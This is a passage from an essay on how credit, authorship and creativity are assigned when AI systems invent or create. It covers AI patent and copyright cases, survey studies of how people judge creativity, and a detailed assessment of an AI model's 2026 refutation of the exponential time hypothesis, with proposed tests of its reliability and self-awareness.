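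Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture made by another of his systems. In 2025 a US appeals court held that US copyright law requires a human author, and in 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. The appeals court's ruling still lets people claim copyright in what they make with AI, but the US Copyright Office said in 2025 that prompts alone generally give a user too little control over the result to make that user its author. Britain's 1988 copyright act instead named the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

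None of these decisions settles whether a machine can invent or create. The British judges were interpreting the word "inventor" in a statute, and they assumed, as Thaler claimed, that DABUS had produced the inventions by itself. Patents and copyright exist mainly to encourage useful work and to settle who may profit from it, and a machine needs no encouragement. Changing these laws would not make DABUS any more or less inventive. Legal authorship can also differ from credit when no machine is involved. In the United States, a company is normally the legal author of what its employees write at work, even if its directors have never read it.

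### How people misjudge the shares

People divide credit differently depending on whether they are told that a human or an AI did the work. In the survey mentioned earlier, which Caterina Moruzzi ran in July 2021 and describes in *Creative Agents* (Moruzzi, 2023), 161 people read short stories about painting a picture and discovering a vaccine. In each story, a human, an AI system or a team of both did the work. Participants rated the AI systems lower than humans doing the same task, and their judgements of creativity and authorship both rose with the agency they saw. When a person and an AI worked together, most participants called the AI a tool.

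Moruzzi's stories have no correct answers, so these ratings can't prove that anyone was mistaken. Learning that a machine painted a picture may be a reason to think differently about how it was made. Moruzzi acknowledges that the survey came before the public had much experience with image generators and chatbots.

Professional critics may also give credit and blame unevenly. In *Spectrum of creative agencies in AI-based art*, Loivaranta, Hautala and Lundman (2025) analysed 39 articles about AI art published between 1993 and 2023 in six newspapers, including *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *The Times of India*. Of these, 25 were conventional reviews. The researchers coded how each article described the roles of the artist and the AI, and whether its verdict was mostly positive or negative.

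They found seven ways of describing who was creative, from an artist using a tool to a mixture of people and machines in which nobody could locate the source of the creativity. Favourable reviews most often credited the artist, alone or in partnership with the AI. Unfavourable ones often blamed the AI. Only one clearly positive article gave an AI a central creative role, and it was about a robot that the reviewer called "gracious and humble".

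This looks like a bias toward crediting the artists for successes and blaming the machine for failures. But the artists may really have done more in the better works, and the study had no independent measure of who did what. One of the articles includes a more direct comparison from the composer David Cope, who wrote a program that composes in the style of famous composers. Cope was not a neutral observer, but he said that listeners who thought a human had written the program's music were obviously moved, and that they wouldn't admit it once he told them how he had made it. The music was the same, so their opinion of its maker must have changed what they said about it.

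Researchers at Aalto University in Finland found that people thought a robot more creative when they watched it draw than when they saw only the finished drawing. Watching the robot's arm move doesn't reveal who designed the picture, so an observer could easily credit the robot with a programmer's work.

People who use AI in their own work may make the opposite mistake. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues studied 125 interviews that an AI agent conducted for Anthropic with creative professionals about their work. They noticed that some interviewees described handing large parts of a project to AI and then said they were fully in charge.

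To test this, the researchers sorted phrases such as "I make decisions" and "I use AI" by whether they suggested human or AI agency. Phrases about AI were common when people explained how they worked, and phrases about human control returned when they said who was in charge. However, the interviewer had first asked them to describe "how AI fits into your creative process" and later asked who made the creative decisions, which could explain much of the change in wording. It is also doubtful that "I use AI" suggests AI agency, since "I use a pencil" doesn't suggest that the pencil has agency.

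Vintar and colleagues then asked nine experienced professionals from similar fields to rate AI's contribution in 120 of the interviews, without showing them the answers about who was in control. On average they credited AI with about 32 per cent of the idea development and 24 per cent of the authorship. In a quarter of the interviews they gave it at least 40 per cent of the authorship. The raters found the task hard, and each field had only one rater. The design rater gave AI no authorship because the law doesn't recognise it as an author. Vintar and colleagues conclude that their results only weakly support the suspicion that creative professionals underestimate AI's part.

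In one interview, a photographer described using AI to add red trim and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress. The rater gave AI 90 per cent for both ideas and authorship, although the photographer claimed to drive the creative decisions most of the time. Neither answer seems right for this job, because the main idea came from the client, who had asked for the trim and the heart. The AI made the changes in minutes, and the photographer adjusted the prompts until the result was good enough to send.

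## A worked assessment of an AI system that solved a mathematical problem

On 16 October 2026 an unreleased Claude model at Anthropic found an algorithm that refuted a 27-year-old hypothesis about how long certain logic problems take to solve. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the model found the "core algorithm" with 14 million tokens of output and "no human input", and that researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Judging this system is harder than judging AlphaGo, because Anthropic has published a proof but very little about how the model arrived at it.

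### 3-SAT and the exponential time hypothesis

Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bob and Carol. At least one of them must come. If Ann and Bob both come, Carol must come too, and if Ann and Carol both come, so must Bob. Write *a* for "Ann comes", and so on, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The host's conditions are then

(*a* ∨ *b* ∨ *c*) ∧ (¬*a* ∨ ¬*b* ∨ *c*) ∧ (¬*a* ∨ *b* ∨ ¬*c*)

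There are 2³ = 8 possible guest lists, and each of the three conditions rules out a different one, so five lists work. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any list works when there are *n* possible guests and each condition mentions three of them. Checking the lists one by one takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. With thirty guests there are about a billion lists, and each extra guest doubles the number.

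Computer scientists had long known faster methods, the best of which take roughly 1.31ⁿ steps. An extra guest then adds about 31 per cent to the work instead of 100 per cent, but the growth is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth was unavoidable. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on its hardest inputs. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

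The new algorithm's running time is

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

where O hides a constant multiplier. As *n* grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any *c* anyone might choose, and ETH is false. It falls extremely slowly, however. If we ignore the hidden constant and take logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 when *n* is 65,536 and reaches one half only when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

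The result therefore matters for theory but hardly at all for practice. Fortnow (2026), a complexity theorist, predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods that working programs already use for such problems. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), he explains that the conclusions people drew from ETH have lost their support, though some may turn out to be true for other reasons.

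### Which system found the algorithm

"No human input" presumably means that nobody guided the mathematics once the work had begun, since somebody must have started the model. Anthropic's statement about the discovery omits the prompt, the tools, and the number of attempts and threads. The prompt could matter a great deal, because a mathematician asked to settle whether ETH is true has a harder job than one who is told it is false and asked to find the algorithm.

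Fourteen million tokens is about as much text as a hundred novels. That is probably too much for one thread to hold in context, so the model may have relied on saved notes, summaries or a team of agents. Anthropic gave a much fuller account of an August result about the Riemann zeta function, which an unreleased Claude found using 31 million tokens. A staff member who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When told to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. The October model may have worked similarly, but no public information shows that it was the same model or had the same set-up.

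The best candidate for credit is the October system, meaning the model together with whatever notes, tools and helper agents it used to find the algorithm. If the notes were essential, crediting the weights alone would leave out part of what produced the algorithm. Most of Anthropic had nothing to do with it, so the company as a whole is too large a candidate. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the log. It could also rerun the system without its notes, or without its search tool if it had one, to find out which parts the system needed.

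This candidate does not include the later work on the paper, because Anthropic's researchers took part in that work and the models that wrote the computer-checked proof may have been running in other threads.

### Whether the success was luck

The result is proved, and Anthropic has a version checked in Lean. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, a person still had to read the statement that Lean was checking. Anthropic and OpenAI refuted ETH separately, and Novaknown reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read the formal statements from both. Others have since refuted ETH by simpler routes, so the result doesn't depend on any one file.

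One success usually says little about ability, but a long proof is an unusual kind of success because so much has to go right. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a system gets each step right nine times in ten, independently. The chance of a correct proof is

0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

or less than one in a billion. Real steps aren't independent, and a system can go back and repair them. Still, no company could produce such a proof by running a careless system many times and keeping the best attempt. The October system must have been good either at taking correct steps or at finding the incorrect ones.

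It is less clear how often the system solves whole problems. Anthropic would have to report how many the system attempted and how many of its supposed proofs were wrong. These two numbers bear on different verdicts. Someone who solves one problem in 20, and claims a solution only when she has one, knows that her solution is right. If she claims 20 solutions and only one is right, she doesn't know that even that one is right, unless she has some other way to tell which it is.

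The two rates can be far apart. OpenAI's system failed on most of the problems it attempted, but few of its published solutions are known to be wrong. In early October, the company released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the system had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it attempted. By mid-November, three of the papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People may yet find more errors, and OpenAI presumably held back the attempts it knew had failed. None of this tells us either rate for Claude.

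If Anthropic has kept the October weights, it can test whether the result is repeatable by giving the same problem to 20 fresh copies that have never seen the algorithm and have no internet access. Nobody could run this test on a human mathematician, who can't forget a proof and start again. Anthropic should also give the copies other open problems, chosen in advance, and publish every outcome. If only one run in 20 refuted ETH, that would still be remarkable, and it would show roughly how much the October success depended on a lucky start.

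### Whether it can use the result and find its own errors

Anthropic's algorithm counts all the solutions to a 3-SAT formula, so for the host's conditions it would return "five" and not just "yes". This is more than refuting ETH required. It isn't clear whether the October system identified this ability or whether it was discovered while researchers were helping to write the paper.

Some evidence about error-checking also comes from later work. Anthropic's paper, as Novaknown quotes it, says that AI models wrote the Lean proof and "other instances of the same models" reviewed it. AI models also compared it with the printed proof. Lean is a more independent check than a second copy of the same model. If Lean found the mistakes, the models deserve credit for repairing them but not for noticing them.

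Other Claude models have kept very long arguments consistent. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems that had to fit together. This makes it more believable that the October system could do something similar, but it isn't a test of that system, and Lean checked the work in this case too.

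A tester could test this directly by making 40 copies of the October system's proof, putting a mistake, such as a reversed inequality, in half of them, and giving each copy to a fresh thread without access to Lean. She would then count how many faulty and how many sound proofs the threads rejected. For a fair comparison, complexity theorists would read the same copies for the same length of time.

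To find out whether the system can draw consequences, she should include questions for which the tempting answer is wrong. One is whether the algorithm speeds up the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The tempting answer is yes, because every such problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that the translation adds so many variables that nothing is gained. A system that had only learned to recite "ETH is false" would probably miss this.

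Another good question is how large a formula has to be before the algorithm does better than trying every possibility. OpenAI's paper doesn't state this figure for its own algorithm, but Szeider calculates it in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The version with the best running time is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that any computer could store. The October system should be able to do the same calculation for its own algorithm. The answer depends on details of the construction, so it would be hard to guess.

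People can also check a proof without being able to do much with it. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until every step seemed right. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow "had nothing." Now that AI helps to write so many papers, some theorists want universities to examine more closely whether job candidates understand their own work. One method they suggest, according to *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), is a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard and answers questions. The same examination would suit Claude, provided the copy being examined had not read other people's explanations of the result.

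### Whether anything bears on its self-awareness

Anthropic's statement that Claude found the algorithm is the company's report about the model, and no explanation from Claude itself is public. For the zeta result, Anthropic did publish Claude's own explanation of how it reached its answer, and anyone with the log could compare the explanation with it. But that explanation came from a system that may have been quite different from the one that found the algorithm.

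The tests in which researchers injected concepts into older Claude models don't supply the missing evidence, because they involved large artificial disturbances, whereas a mathematician needs to know which step she is unsure of.

Anthropic may already have the data for a better test. If the model marked some steps as doubtful before anyone translated the proof into Lean, researchers could check whether those were the steps that later needed repair. They should also ask a different model to find the weak steps in the same written proof. If the second model did equally well, the first model's doubts would show good mathematical judgement but no special access to its own states.

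To test whether the system recognises its work as its own, a researcher could mix the approaches it abandoned with ones another model abandoned, rewrite them all in the same style, and ask a thread that still has the notes to pick out the system's approaches. The notes would have to be incomplete, because otherwise the thread could look up the answer.

### Whether the idea was new

Nobody had published a refutation of ETH before October 2026, so the result was new to the world. It is harder to say whether the idea behind it was new. The paper's 92 references include work on logic problems, on arrays of numbers called tensors, and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that few people would expect to find in a paper about 3-SAT. The references suggest, though only weakly, that the model found the algorithm by combining ideas from distant fields, which would be creative in Boden's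 combinational sense. The evidence is weak because references can be added while a paper is being written.

OpenAI's model found its own refutation on the same day, with the same running time. Claude's algorithm was still new to Claude, just as Leibniz's work took nothing away from Newton's. But the second refutation suggests that any sufficiently strong system that had read the recent literature could have found the idea. This makes it less likely that Claude succeeded by chance, but it also makes the idea less distinctive of Claude.

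Two discoveries are fully independent only if they have no common source. In July, Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* described two groups that had reached proofs with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, used in different ways. Claude and OpenAI's model come from different companies, but they have probably learned from many of the same papers. It would also help to know why both companies' models were working on ETH that week, since a rumour had started OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

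Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted versions of the proof that gave up some speed to make the argument easier to follow. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) reproduces their statement that the main ideas were their own but they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches.

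The two people who fit a proof into 18 pages had an enormous advantage, because they already knew that ETH was false. For 27 years researchers had no such assurance, and many had built on the assumption that it was true. The short proof therefore doesn't show that the original discovery was uncreative. If an elementary proof was available all that time and nobody found it, the hard part was probably seeing where to look, or thinking it worth looking at all.

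The simpler proofs can help locate the new idea. An expert could list the steps that Claude's proof shares with the later ones, then search papers from before October for each step. A step that every proof needs and no earlier paper contains would be the best candidate for what Claude contributed. If every step were old, Claude's contribution would be combining them. Anthropic could also search the model's training data and any files it opened during the run for someone else's unpublished draft.

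On present evidence, the October system deserves most of the credit for finding Anthropic's algorithm. The paper's host page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts", and it is hard to see how people could have supplied an idea they only partly understood. The researchers behind the earlier work deserve credit for the methods the system used. Nobody outside Anthropic can say who deserves credit for choosing the problem.

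### A calculator and a careless student

A pocket calculator multiplies 37 by 48 and shows 1,776. The calculator clearly produced the answer, which is correct, and it will produce the same answer tomorrow. But if a worn contact made it show 1,176, nothing else in the machine would detect the error. It also can't use the answer to work out whether 1,800 eggs will fit into 37 trays of 48. Its low-battery sign is a crude way of monitoring its own reliability, and nobody has publicly shown even that much for the October system. The multiplication isn't creative, because although a calculator can easily produce a number nobody has ever written down, it has no way to identify which numbers are worth having.

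The careless student, who picked her method on a whim, is plainly the one who solved the exam problem. Her answer is correct, but she might choose a wrong method on a similar problem. She could use the answer in the next part of the question, and might notice if it came out absurdly large. She is also the only one of the three who certainly has some self-awareness, since she can say that she guessed. Her solution was new to her, although the examiner already had it.

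The October system might resemble her in one respect. If it had chosen its approach at random and happened to be right, its success would have been partly luck, however skilfully it worked out the details. But a system that tries hundreds of approaches and drops those that fail isn't choosing on a whim. A reader could tell from the log which happened.

### The verdicts under different standards

For the two kinds of creativity in the table, the system must have made something new and valuable.

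| Standard | October system | Pocket calculator | Careless student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental knowledge: a reliable process gives the true answer | Probably | Yes | No |
| Justified true belief | Yes, if it has beliefs | No | No |
| Virtue reliabilism, with cognitive integration | Plausible, but needs the planted-fault test | No | No |
| Reflective knowledge: it also judges its own reliability well | No public evidence | No | No |
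| Creativity as an ability | Probably | No | No |
| Creativity that requires conscious intentions | No public evidence | No | No |

The calculator knows that 37 times 48 is 1,776 under instrumental knowledge but not under virtue reliabilism, because only virtue reliabilism requires that something could have caught a mistake. The student doesn't know her answer under either standard, since she got it by luck. Her conscious intentions and partial awareness of her own state don't make up for an unreliable choice of method.

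The change between the last two rows matters most for the October system. Someone who thinks creativity is an ability can already say that the system was probably creative, because it had to solve many smaller problems to refute ETH. Even 20 more refutations of famous hypotheses wouldn't justify that conclusion for someone who thinks creativity requires conscious intentions. The two could therefore agree about everything in the log and still disagree about whether the system was creative.

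A verdict can also depend on which candidate is assessed. If Lean counts as part of the system, the verdict on instrumental knowledge changes from "probably" to "yes", because the combined system accepts only proofs that pass Lean's check. Part of the credit for avoiding mistakes then belongs to Lean, which played no part in devising the algorithm.
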